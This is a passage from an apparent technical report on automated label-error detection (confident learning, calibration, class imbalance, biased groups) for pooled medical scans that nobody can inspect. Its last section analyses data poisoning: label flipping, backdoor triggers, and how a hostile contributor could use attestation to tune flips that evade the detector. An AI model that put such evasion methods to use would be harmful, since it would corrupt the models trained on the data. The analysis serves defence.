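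The flags may also have missed most of the errors. The 348 confirmed errors make up 0.5% of the images, but when Banbury and colleagues checked 500 images from a training set with the same kind of labels, 6.8% were wrong. The validation and test labels were more complete, so their error rate may have been lower. If the rate was similar, confident learning found fewer than a tenth of the errors.

If nobody had inspected the flagged images, a program could have deleted them or, since there are only two classes, switched their labels. Deleting them would have removed 1,956 correctly labelled images along with the 348 wrongly labelled ones. Switching the labels would have corrected 348 and made 1,956 wrong, raising the share of wrong labels by 2.3 percentage points.

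Banbury and colleagues concluded that they could not fully automate the cleaning, and that checking the flags in the training sets would take too much work. They then paid about $7,090 to have three people label every validation and test image. They estimated that doing the same for the six million training images would cost about $600,000.

Less labor-intensive correction did help on the larger of their two training sets, where an estimated 15.2% of labels were wrong. A technique from an entrant in a public competition reduced this to 9.8%, and a small model trained on the corrected set reached 87.1% test accuracy instead of 82.3%. When a set has that many errors, an imperfect correction is more likely to do more good than harm.

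### A review of 400,000 documents

Larson and Leach also measured recall, which was possible because their team reviewed a whole dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators published no definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for each. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years recording whether each page fitted its category, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

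They found errors in 10.5% of the labels. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 categories, and most of the others belong in a different category. Among the 40,000 test pages, 4,317 had a wrong label and 402 had labels that remained uncertain. Larson and Leach counted both groups as wrong when they scored confident learning, which gives a noise rate of 11.8%.

They trained each of eleven models three times on the original labels of the training pages, then ran the standard cleanlab software on the models' predictions for the test pages. The table gives the averages in percent. Accuracy means agreement with the original labels.

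| Model | Input | Accuracy | Estimated noise rate | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Image | 89.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 22.6 |
| SqueezeNet | Image | 88.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 44.9 | 16.4 |
| VGG-16 | Image | 91.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 42.6 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 21.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Image | 91.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 44.8 | 20.3 |
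| DiT-base | Image | 92.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 47.1 | 15.8 |
| BERT-base | Text | 92.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | Text | 92.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 51.2 | 22.1 |
| LayoutLM-base | Image and text | 93.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 52.1 | 20.6 |
| LayoutLMv3-base | Image and text | 94.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 57.1 | 10.5 |

The estimated noise rates were between a sixth and a half of the true rate, and confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels with every model. On CIFAR's human labels, it had found 64–82%. The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, gave the lowest estimate and the lowest recall, so choosing a model by accuracy, the natural choice when nobody can inspect the data, would have meant using the worst one for finding errors.

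Deleting the flagged pages would have lowered the share of wrong labels only slightly, from 11.8% to about 10.8% with LayoutLMv3 and about 9.7% with VGG-16. Deleting the pages flagged with VGG-16 would also have removed about 1,450 correctly labelled pages.

Three other removal rules in the software found only 8.6–25.4% of the wrong labels. The simple rule without class thresholds did better. It found 23.5–38.4% of the wrong labels, and 38.3–53.3% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The ranking was still useful for a reviewer, because 34.5–40.0% of the 4,719 most suspicious pages had wrong labels, about three times as many as in a random selection of the same size.

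Larson and Leach also trained the models on corrected labels and ran the method on the corrected test set. It still flagged 0.9–3.8% of the pages, compared with 2.2–6.6% before the corrections. The ranges overlap, so a flagged share of 3% could come from a set with almost no known errors or from one in which an eighth of the labels are wrong.

The figures by category, averaged over the eleven models, show how badly the number of flags can mislead. All values are percentages.

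| Category | Wrong labels | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7 | 5.6 | 68.5 | 12.3 |
| Budget | 21.3 | 5.2 | 63.5 | 14.9 |
| Form | 16.5 | 10.6 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| Questionnaire | 15.2 | 5.9 | 55.8 | 20.1 |
| Invoice | 14.8 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 16.6 |
| Scientific report | 13.2 | 10.3 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Handwritten | 12.7 | 3.4 | 70.3 | 16.4 |
| Email | 11.1 | 0.8 | 68.9 | 5.1 |
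| Advertisement | 10.9 | 4.8 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| News article | 9.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Scientific publication | 8.3 | 4.0 | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| Memo | 8.1 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 21.5 |
| Presentation | 6.3 | 9.0 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| File folder | 5.7 | 1.9 | 55.0 | 16.6 |
| Specification | 3.4 | 3.5 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| Resume | 1.5 | 1.6 | 39.1 | 32.0 |

A checker who saw only the flagged shares would suspect presentations (9.0%) more than letters (5.6%), although letters had about five times as many wrong labels. Emails would look cleanest, with 0.8% flagged, but 11.1% of them had wrong labels. Comparing hospitals by their flagged shares could mislead a checker in the same way.

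### Errors that the model learns

LayoutLMv3's predictions matched 94.8% of the original labels on pages it had not trained on. Reviewers judged 11.8% of those labels wrong, so the model must have repeated more than half of the wrong labels. Even if every mismatch, 5.2% of the pages, fell on a wrong label, the model would still have repeated a wrong label on 6.6% of the pages.

Larson and Leach attribute this to errors that consistently go in the same direction. When nobody has defined the boundary between two categories, the same kind of page repeatedly gets the wrong label in both the training set and the test set, so the model learns the mistake along with the task. They expect area under the margin and loss-based ranking to have the same weakness, because these methods also judge labels using a model trained on those same labels.

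Letters are the clearest case. The reviewers moved 3,878 of them to another category, 84% of them to memos. The dataset also contains about 23,000 correctly labelled memos, so if memos had been mislabelled at random, the models would have trained on about seven correct labels for every wrong one and should have rejected most of the wrong ones. But confident learning flagged only 12% of the wrong labels among letters, so the mistakes probably fall on particular kinds of memo that a model can recognise.

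An extreme example is a placeholder page with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Text recognition found the phrase "image not available" on 494 scanned pages, 375 of them labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. The placeholder fits none of the categories, so all 54 labels are wrong. A detector that uses these predictions can't flag the 43 pages labelled "advertisement". It could flag the other 11, but it would suggest "advertisement" for them, which is also wrong.

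Pages that fit no category give the model no better class to propose, but this did little to lower recall. Confident learning found 11.1–26.1% of the wrong labels that had a correct alternative and 10.3–22.3% of the others. The test set also isn't fully independent of the training set, because 35% of its pages have a copy or near-copy there, such as the same form filled in twice. This probably isn't the main cause of the low recall, since recall should then be lowest where copies are most common. Recall was 36% for specifications, 82% of which have a copy or near-copy, and 5% for emails, 7% of which have one.

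### Correct labels on hard examples

The opposite failure is flagging a correct label because the example is difficult. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often this happens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate teams have relabelled. The main reference was ReImageNet, for which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. By that reference, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

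Guo ran 66 public classifiers on the images and counted how many labels each one contradicted. ResNet-50 contradicted about a quarter of the labels, and 28% of those were wrong. All 66 classifiers contradicted the label on 1,892 images, and 61% of those labels were wrong. Requiring unanimity removes a larger share of the correctly labelled images from the flagged set than of the wrongly labelled ones, because some classifier usually recognises a hard but correctly labelled image. When the label is wrong, a classifier that recognises the object still contradicts it.

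The unanimous vote had lower recall, catching about 21% of the wrong labels, while ResNet-50 alone caught about 63%. These figures can be calculated from the precision, the flagged share and the noise rate. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average self-confidence and flagging the same number gave almost the same precision, 58%, and 77% of the flagged images were the same. Guo therefore treats a strict vote of this kind as another label-error detector.

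Even when all 66 classifiers rejected the label, 39% of the flags were false. About two thirds of the falsely flagged images showed several labelled objects. The original label correctly named one of them, but the classifiers predicted another. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) found that human annotators disagreed much more about CIFAR-10 images that leading models misclassify than about random CIFAR-10 images.

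On a cleaner dataset, requiring all the models to agree can raise precision more than the base rate suggests. Only 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test labels differ from the most common human answer, yet about half of the 13 to 36 test images flagged by Guo's strictest votes had wrong labels. In one vote, 7 of the 13 flagged images had wrong labels, but the vote missed more than 90% of the roughly 80 wrong labels in the test set. A checker who would rather leave errors in the data than delete good examples could use such a vote inside an enclave, if it can train enough models. The vote would not help against a mistake that all the models have learned, like the one about placeholder pages.

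### Objects that nobody labelled

In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object, and the most common error is a missing box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, studied pedestrians in KITTI, a public set of street scenes. For the 1,497 images they audited, they collected about 48 answers per box on average and found 330 pedestrians with a missing or badly placed box. The two models they used to propose errors could find at most 186 and 260 of these, which left up to 44% undetected. With smaller pedestrians included, the models missed up to 66%. A model can flag a missing box only where it predicts an object, so ranking the flags differently would not recover the rest.

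A year later, the same group extended this to four datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). They had annotators search the images again and collected at least 11 opinions on the class of each object. They then scored several methods for finding label errors on the real errors this revealed. The table gives precision and recall in percent. "Model confidence" ranks the objects that the model found and the original annotators did not, most confident first. "Loss inspection" uses the model's loss on each object, and ObjectLab is a tool from the makers of cleanlab. MetaDetect trains a second model to judge which of the first model's predictions are correct.

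| Detector | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 28 / 44 | 38 / 51 | 57 / 62 | 37 / 54 |
| Loss inspection | 19 / 41 | 14 / 31 | 21 / 25 | 7 / 14 |
| ObjectLab | 24 / 39 | 35 / 28 | 41 / 34 | 29 / 23 |
| MetaDetect | 24 / 34 | 30 / 33 | 51 / 16 | 43 / 31 |

The plain ranking by confidence beat all three specialised methods on every dataset. Earlier papers had tested these methods mostly on planted errors, where they did well, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between planted and real errors. They compared their results with those earlier ones, not with results on planted errors in the same images, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of the gap. The figures are also optimistic, because each detector used the threshold that gave it the best combination of precision and recall, which can only be found when the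 errors are already known.

These results apply only partly to datasets with one label per image, because wrong classes affected at most 2.6% of the original boxes. The other errors were missing or misplaced boxes. The closest medical case is a scan on which a doctor has to mark every lesion.

### Whether the reviewers are right

Every figure so far depends on reviewers whose own judgments are uncertain. On a sample of 1,500 RVL-CDIP pages, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That usually counts as substantial, but they still disagreed on a fair number of pages. Some labels also count as errors only because of rules that Larson and Leach chose. Scanned cheques appeared under both budget and invoice, and Larson and Leach assigned them to budget because cheques were more common there, so a detector that accepts a cheque labelled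 "invoice" hasn't clearly made a mistake.

This can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if half of the supposedly wrong labels that confident learning missed were right, recall would rise from 10.5% to 19% with LayoutLMv3 and from 22.8% to 37% with VGG-16. The noise rate would be about 6.5% with LayoutLMv3 and 7.2% with VGG-16, still above the estimates of 2.0% and 6.0%.

The reviewers may also have been too lenient. They received the pages in batches from one category and judged whether each page fitted it, and people tend to accept a suggested label. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking about the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised support for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, but not at all in KITTI. If the RVL-CDIP reviewers had the same tendency, the true number of wrong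 labels is higher than they reported and the recall of confident learning is lower.

Reviewers who follow different instructions can reach different verdicts. ReaL, the second relabelling of ImageNet, asked people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. It finds 15.7% of the labels wrong, compared with 11.1% in ReImageNet, and the two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images. On a random sample of 292 images, only 36% of the labels that ReaL rejects are wrong according to ReImageNet. Guo's main result holds under both, because among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share of wrong labels is 61% by one reference and 69% by the other. Verdicts on groups of images are thus more reliable than the verdicts on single images that deletion depends on.

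The number of errors found depends as much on how an error is defined as on how careful the reviewers are. In KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues counted 22,710 missing boxes when they included every object that most annotators recognised, but only 961 when they included only objects at least 40 pixels high on which 80% of the annotators agreed. Experts who searched samples of the images estimated that the new annotations still missed 4–12% of the visible objects, compared with 11–42% for the original annotations. Some flags counted as false may therefore point to real objects that everyone overlooked, so the precision in the table may be somewhat too low.

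In the cheapest procedure of the 2025 study, 11 people answered only whether each box showed a pedestrian. This introduced several hundred errors, and Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. Their more careful procedure took about three times as long per box.

If no person may look at the data, a program inside the enclave could review the labels instead. Guo tested two commercial models that can interpret images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had got wrong, this method had a precision of 86% and a recall of 68%. On random images, precision fell to 68% and recall to 47%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier had failed on them, the two models found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified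 without seeing any model's answer. Relying on the models alone would have made ImageNet-A look much cleaner than it is.

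## Experiments with unequal class sizes

In a screening programme, most eyes are healthy and only a few scans show advanced disease. A number of label errors that hardly matters in the large class can outnumber the correct labels in the small class, where detectors have the most trouble.

### Ninety-nine wrong labels in a rare class

Suppose a dataset has 9,900 healthy scans and 100 with advanced disease, and data entry errors change 1% of the healthy labels to "advanced". That makes 99 wrong labels, a noise rate of 0.99% over the whole dataset. But 199 scans are now labeled "advanced", and about half of those labels are wrong.

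With ideal probabilities, confident learning would still find all 99 mislabelled scans. An ideal model gives every healthy scan a probability of 0.99 for "healthy" and every advanced scan a probability of 1 for "advanced". The threshold is then 0.99 for "healthy" and (100 × 1 + 99 × 0.01) / 199 = 0.51 for "advanced". The 99 mislabelled scans reach only the threshold for "healthy", so the method flags them, and it does not flag the 100 advanced scans.

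However, the mislabelled scans only just reach that threshold. No advanced scan is labelled "healthy", so the threshold stays at 0.99 and the theorem allows no prediction error. A real model's predictions scatter around their average, and any mislabelled scan that falls even slightly below the average is not counted. The default rule will therefore miss some of the 99 even with a good model.

A real model also has to learn the rare class from those 199 labels. With four-fold cross-validation, each model trains on about 149 of them, of which about 75 are correct. Recognising healthy scans is easy, because 99% of them are labelled correctly. But 75 correct examples may not cover every form of advanced disease, and a model that doesn't recognise a scan tends to predict the common class.

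### What the class thresholds correct

Suppose the model is unsure about the rare class and gives every advanced scan 0.30 for "advanced" and 0.70 for "healthy", while it gives every healthy scan 0.97 for "healthy". The simple rule, which flags any label other than the most probable class, would flag all 199 scans labelled "advanced". Confident learning avoids this by using a threshold for each class, which is (100 × 0.30 + 99 × 0.03) / 199 = 0.17 for "advanced" and 0.97 for "healthy". The advanced scans are above the "advanced" threshold but below the "healthy" one, so confident learning keeps their labels and flags only the 99 mislabelled healthy scans.

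The thresholds therefore correct for lower average confidence in one class. They don't help when the model misclassifies some of the rare scans as common ones. Suppose 30 of the 100 advanced scans show an unusual form of the disease and get the same probabilities as healthy scans. The method flags 129 scans, 99 of them mislabelled. A precision of 77% is very good for data with a 1% noise rate, but deleting the flagged scans would remove 30% of the patients with advanced disease, all with the unusual form. A class threshold can't separate these 30 scans from the 99 errors because they have the same scores. Separating them takes more examples or better features.

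How many examples a class needs depends on the method. *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes* (Marks, Griffin and Corso, 2024) trains a small network for each class to reconstruct the features of its images. For each image, it divides the reconstruction error of the network for the labeled class by the smallest error of any other class's network. A ratio above 1 suggests a wrong label. Averaged over a dataset, the ratio behaved smoothly once each class had at least 20 examples, and 100 per class was often enough for the method's best results. In a pool of 1,000 scans, many rare grades would have fewer than 100 examples, and some would have fewer than 20.

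### Calibrating the model first

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Classifiers trained on unequal classes are often overconfident about the large class and underconfident about the small one. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested whether correcting this miscalibration improves detectors of wrong labels.

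Their first illustration has 100 points in two crescent shapes, 90 in one class and 10 in the other, with five wrong labels planted in each class. Without calibration, the area under the margin ranked the whole minority class, including its correctly labelled points, as the ten most suspicious points. After calibration, the ten most suspicious points came from both classes and no longer included the correctly labelled minority points.

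Another experiment used text messages, 90% legitimate and 10% spam, that keyword rules had labelled. Before calibration, the five messages with the most suspicious labels were all labelled "spam", and two of those labels were wrong. After calibration, only one of the top five was labelled "spam", and three of the five labels were wrong, including two real spam messages labelled "legitimate".

The main test used the 19 text and tabular datasets from the benchmark of George and colleagues, in which hand-written rules gave between 3% and 50% of examples the wrong label. It covered four detectors: the area under the margin, the loss after training, average self-confidence on unseen examples, and the share of models that agree with the given label. Chibane and colleagues used a linear model and calibrated it on held-out data in two ways. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy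 observed at that level, while keeping the confidences in the same order. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.

Without calibration, the filter removed examples from the smaller classes faster than the others as it discarded more data. Calibration made the rates equal. Chibane and colleagues then trained a final classifier on the filtered data. Depending on the detector, isotonic regression lowered the classifier's test loss on 12 to 15 of the 19 datasets and raised it on 1 to 4, while Platt scaling lowered it on 12 to 16 and raised it on 1 to 3.

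How much calibration restored varied widely. The table shows the test loss with the self-confidence detector and isotonic regression, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | Detector alone | Detector, calibrated | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 26% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Amazon reviews | 25% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Spambase | 25% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
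| AG News | 19% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Phishing | 21% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Text messages | 3% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Calibration made a useless detector as good as perfect filtering on the Yelp reviews, but it didn't change the loss on the text messages, the earlier example of the problem.

These results provide little evidence about the class thresholds of confident learning, because the detector that Chibane and colleagues call CleanLab uses only the average self-confidence. They did test an older adjustment that, much like the thresholds, subtracts each class's average confidence. It neither protected the small classes nor improved the final classifier. For two of the four detectors, the results were identical with and without this adjustment on all 19 datasets. The adjustment should reorder the examples, so the cause may be the implementation.

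A bigger problem for anyone who cannot inspect the data is that the gains came from a calibration set with clean labels. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on labels as noisy as the training data, the calibrated detector was about as likely to do worse than the uncalibrated one as to do better. They conclude that calibration does no significant harm even then, but these results give no reason to expect it to help. They also used clean validation data to choose how much to filter.

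The clean set can be small. Calibration began to help with a few dozen examples, and the gains levelled off after about 100. The five hospitals could have several doctors agree on the grades of 100 scans, but a random sample of 100 from the 10,000-scan example would contain only about one scan with advanced disease. They would have to include more such scans on purpose and correct for the changed proportions.

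### Errors that drain the rare class

In the errors described so far, common examples were given the rare class's label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, argue that annotators more often give rare cases a common label. Their medical example is pneumothorax (collapsed lung) misdiagnosed as pneumonia.

In the 10,000-scan example, suppose that 10 of the 100 advanced scans are labeled "healthy" and there are no other errors. Only 0.1% of the healthy labels are wrong. A detector with 80% recall and a false-flag rate of 1% would flag 8 of the errors and 99 correct labels. Deleting these 107 scans would do little harm to the healthy class, but it wouldn't return the 8 to the advanced class. Switching all 107 labels would return the 8 but also add 99 healthy scans to the advanced class, so more than half of the "advanced"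 labels would be wrong.

Chen, Li and colleagues added errors of this kind to versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 10 times as many images as the smallest. On CIFAR-100, a noise rate of 40% raised that ratio to 40. Co-teaching, which keeps the examples with small losses, then reached an accuracy of 17.4%, compared with 34.6% for ordinary training on all the labels. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching was more accurate than ordinary training at a noise rate of 10% (82.6% against 75.5%) but much less accurate at 40% (29.6% against 59.4%).

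The likely reason is that the losses of correctly labelled examples from rare classes overlap with those of mislabelled examples from common classes. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) cites earlier research on this overlap and recommends a separate threshold for each class. *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (2024) describes a series of methods that replace or supplement the loss, for example by comparing each example with a typical member of its class.

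### Less noise without better accuracy

In *CARE*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) corrected labels on another version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, at a noise rate of 50%. In the large classes, 36.0% of the labels were wrong, compared with 72.8% in the small ones. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP after different corrections.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, large classes | Accuracy, small classes | Accuracy, all |
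|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 50% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Same correction for all classes, first setting | 24% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Same correction for all classes, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| CARE | 28% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| True | 0% | 86.2% | 82.9% | 84.8% |

Correcting all classes in the same way halved the noise rate but didn't improve accuracy, and in one setting it lowered accuracy by almost three points. CARE compares the given label with two predictions, one from a text description of each class and one from the image, and requires stricter agreement for small classes. It left more wrong labels in the data than the uniform correction did, but gave the best accuracy of the three corrections.

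Corrections that ignored class size did more damage when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Li, Ling and colleagues trained with logit adjustment, which uses the number of labels in each class to compensate for unequal class sizes. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, this method reached 75.3% without correction, 66.7% with a correction that ignored class size, and 76.7% with CARE. On an unequal version of Food-101N, the figures were 83.7%, 77.2% and 84.1%. Moving rare examples into common classes also distorts the label counts that logit adjustment relies on.

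Even CARE left 53.3% of the labels in the small classes wrong, compared with 18.1% in the large ones. CARE also depends on CLIP being able to match images to class names, which is a fair assumption for photographs of animals but doubtful for grades of retinopathy.

### Rare or wrong

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) separates mislabelled examples from rare but valid ones, which it calls atypical. Mislabelled examples should be corrected or removed, while atypical ones may be a reason to collect more like them. None of the 18 scoring methods the paper reviews was tested numerically on rare examples in its original publication. In more than 14,000 experiments with 13 methods, random label errors were much easier to detect than rare examples or errors that depend on the individual image. Methods that follow a model's confidence during training, including the area under the margin, did best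 overall.

But the experiments introduced only one kind of difficulty at a time. A method that ranks both rare and mislabelled examples as difficult would do well in each test but still be unable to tell them apart in a dataset that contains both. *TailedCore* (2025) describes the same problem in methods that look for defects in images of objects. Methods that discard unusual image patches to remove noise also lose the rare classes, while methods that collect varied patches also keep the noise. *TailedCore* first identifies the rare classes, using features of the whole image that small defects barely affect, and then treats them separately.

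### Groups that carry biased labels

Some unequal groups contain examples from several classes. If doctors underestimate disease in one group of patients, the label errors in that group run in one direction, and a detector that ignores the groups may learn the bias as fact. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts confident learning to this problem. The method trains one model on each of two groups, applies both to the whole dataset, and calculates class thresholds for each model. It then removes the examples that either model's confident joint places off the diagonal.

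They also lower the thresholds, because correctly labelled members of a small group often have low confidence. They average log(1 + x + x²/2) instead of the self-confidence x, which turns 0.90 into 0.84 but leaves 0.10 almost unchanged. They then subtract a further margin. On simulated data with 40% of the vulnerable labels flipped, this reduced the test error from 3.6% to 0.9%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole method on four public datasets. They added bias by flipping some negative labels to positive in the privileged group and the same share of positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group. The table shows results when that share was 40%. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive cases that the final model classifies correctly.

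| Dataset | Error, confident learning | Error, adapted | Gap, confident learning | Gap, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 25.1% | 16.8% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 49.8% | 31.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Law school | 16.0% | 9.3% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Credit default | 20.5% | 19.3% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The adapted method did better throughout, but these figures measure the final model, not how many flags in each group were right. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) examined the flags directly, comparing ordinary confident learning, a version that treats the groups separately, and random removal. The version that treats the groups separately found label errors more accurately, especially in the disadvantaged group. In one comparison, ordinary confident learning left that group with worse labels than random removal did.

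Both methods need to know who belongs to which group, and the groups must be large enough to learn from. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) chooses which labels to change partly by how much each change would even out the rate of positive labels between groups, and it raised this measure of equality by 150% on average. That makes sense if the groups should have equal rates, but if one hospital treats sicker patients, the same rule would push correct labels towards the wrong grade.

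### One hospital with most of the rare cases

Suppose the five hospitals contribute 200 scans each, and 40 of the 1,000 scans show advanced disease. Of those 40, 32 come from a specialist clinic at the fifth hospital. With a random four-fold split, each model trains on about 30 advanced scans, including about 24 from that clinic. If the checker instead tests each hospital with a model trained on the other four, the model for the fifth hospital trains on only 8 advanced scans.

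This guards against habitual mistakes, but here it works against an honest hospital. If the model rejects 28 of the 32 labels, the checker sees 14% of the fifth hospital's scans flagged from this grade alone. The figure would be the same if the hospital had graded 28 moderate scans as advanced, and a hospital that changed labels on purpose could blame the flags on an unusual population.

Without relying on the labels, a program in the enclave can use a feature model from elsewhere to measure how close each flagged scan is to the other hospitals' scans. If the scan lies among their moderate scans, its label is more likely to be wrong. If it lies far from all of them, the other hospitals' model had little basis for its prediction, so the flag is weak evidence of a wrong label. A different camera can also increase the distance, so a large distance is a reason to keep the scan but doesn't prove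 that its label is right.

The hospital-level version of Zhang and colleagues' method would train a model on each hospital's own data. Each model would have to learn five grades from 200 scans, and the other four hospitals have only two advanced scans each on average.

### Deleting less

When a checker can't tell rare examples from mislabeled ones, a removal cap or down-weighting can limit the damage. A removal cap sets the largest share of any class that the program may delete. Down-weighting keeps every flagged example but makes it count less in training.

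The next table applies both the cap and down-weighting to the 10,000-scan example. The cap is 20% of the class, and each down-weighted scan counts as a quarter of a scan. In the first case, 99 of the 199 "advanced" labels are wrong, and the detector flags all 99 along with 30 correct ones, with identical scores. In the second, all 100 "advanced" labels are right, and the detector flags the same 30.

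| Remedy | Case 1: right labels kept | Case 1: wrong labels kept | Case 1: share wrong | Case 2: right labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99 | 50% | 100 |
| Delete all flags | 70 | 0 | 0% | 70 |
| Cap at 20% | 91 | 68 | 43% | 80 |
| Count flags as a quarter | 78 | 25 | 24% | 78 |

The cap works well in the second case but leaves most of the errors in the first. Down-weighting is less extreme in both. The checker sees 65% of the class flagged in the first case and 30% in the second, but a badly learned class can reach 65% even when every label is right, so the share flagged doesn't settle which case holds. A checker might base the cap on what the hospitals know about their own grading, such as an earlier audit that found 5% of labels wrong. Researchers don't appear to have tested such caps directly, and the right level would depend on the data.

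Even with down-weighting, a large network can memorise labels that have little weight, so the program also needs to stop training early. The class weights that confident learning applies after removal don't solve the problem either. In the first case, the method estimates that only 70 advanced scans exist, so it gives the remaining 70 a weight of 1 and doesn't make up for the missing 30.

Semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix instead keep the scan, discard its label, and train on a label that the model predicts. If the model mistakes a scan from a rare class for a healthy one, it labels the scan "healthy", so the rare class still shrinks. Ma and colleagues modified such methods by setting a separate selection threshold for each class and making two changes to the training, and they report better results on medical datasets with real label noise. Unlike someone working with data nobody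 can inspect, they did not have to choose their settings blind.

Reporting results by class takes the least computing time and changes none of the data. For each class, an enclave could output the number of labels it flagged and the result of the random-removal comparison. The accuracy estimate for a small class is imprecise, though. If the model gets 16 of 20 advanced test scans right, its true accuracy on that class could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. Flag counts alone are also a poor guide, as Larson and Leach found with emails.

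Small counts can also reveal information about individual patients. A report that one hospital had two flagged scans with advanced disease comes close to describing two people, and the hospitals may have agreed never to disclose such details. The enclave can withhold counts below a minimum such as 10, but these would often be the counts for the rare classes.

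## Attack experiments in which one contributor flips labels

A removal cap stops a detector from removing too many examples from a rare class, but it also protects any wrong labels that a contributor has deliberately put there. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by their goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes it misclassify particular inputs, and a backdoor makes it give the attacker's answer whenever an input carries a hidden mark, called a trigger. Label flipping leaves the images unchanged and can serve any of these goals.

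Deliberate label flips are distributed differently from accidental errors. Suppose graders at five hospitals mislabel 30 of 1,000 scans by accident, with errors at every hospital and in several grades. A hostile hospital could produce the same 3% noise rate by regrading 30 of its own scans of advanced disease as mild. If the pool has only 40 advanced scans, three quarters of them would then have the wrong label.

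In an enclave, attestation also shows a hostile contributor exactly which program will check the data, so the contributor can run the detector privately and keep only the flips that the detector misses.

### Six hundred flips from one contributor

In a hypothetical pool with 1,000 examples of class A and 1,000 of class B, one contributor supplied 600 of the A examples and labelled them all B. Every other label is correct, so the noise rate is 30%.

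If the contributor's images look like everyone else's, a model cannot tell them apart from the other A examples. Of all A examples, 40% carry label A and 60% carry label B, so an ideal model gives each of them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. It gives every B example a probability of 1 for B. The thresholds of confident learning are then

t(A) = 0.4

t(B) = (600 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 1) / 1,600 = 0.85

The 600 flipped examples reach the threshold for A but fall below the threshold for B, so confident learning flags all 600 and nothing else. The simple rule without class thresholds instead flags the 400 correctly labelled A examples and none of the flipped ones.

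The ideal probability of 0.4 exactly equals the threshold, so, as with the 99 mislabelled healthy scans, there is no margin for prediction error. If a real model's predictions scatter evenly around 0.4, the method flags only about 300 of the flipped examples. If it also counts every B example, it estimates about 369 wrong labels (1,600 × 300 / 1,300).

Now suppose the contributor's images are recognisable, for example because its camera leaves a dark border. The model can learn that A examples with a border are labelled B and those without one are labelled A. It then gives the flipped examples probability 1 for B, and both thresholds rise to 1. Confident learning flags nothing and estimates a noise rate of 0%.

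This attack violates the assumption of class-conditional noise because the noise depends on the contributor. The hostile contributor mislabels every A example, while the others mislabel none. The theorem would use the average rate of 60%, which is wrong for every A example in the pool. The method also counts every example, so the checker gets no warning.

### Leaving a contributor out

Random cross-validation hides these flips just as it hides a hospital's habitual mistakes. With four random folds, each model trains on about 450 of the 600 flipped examples and predicts the same false labels for the other 150.

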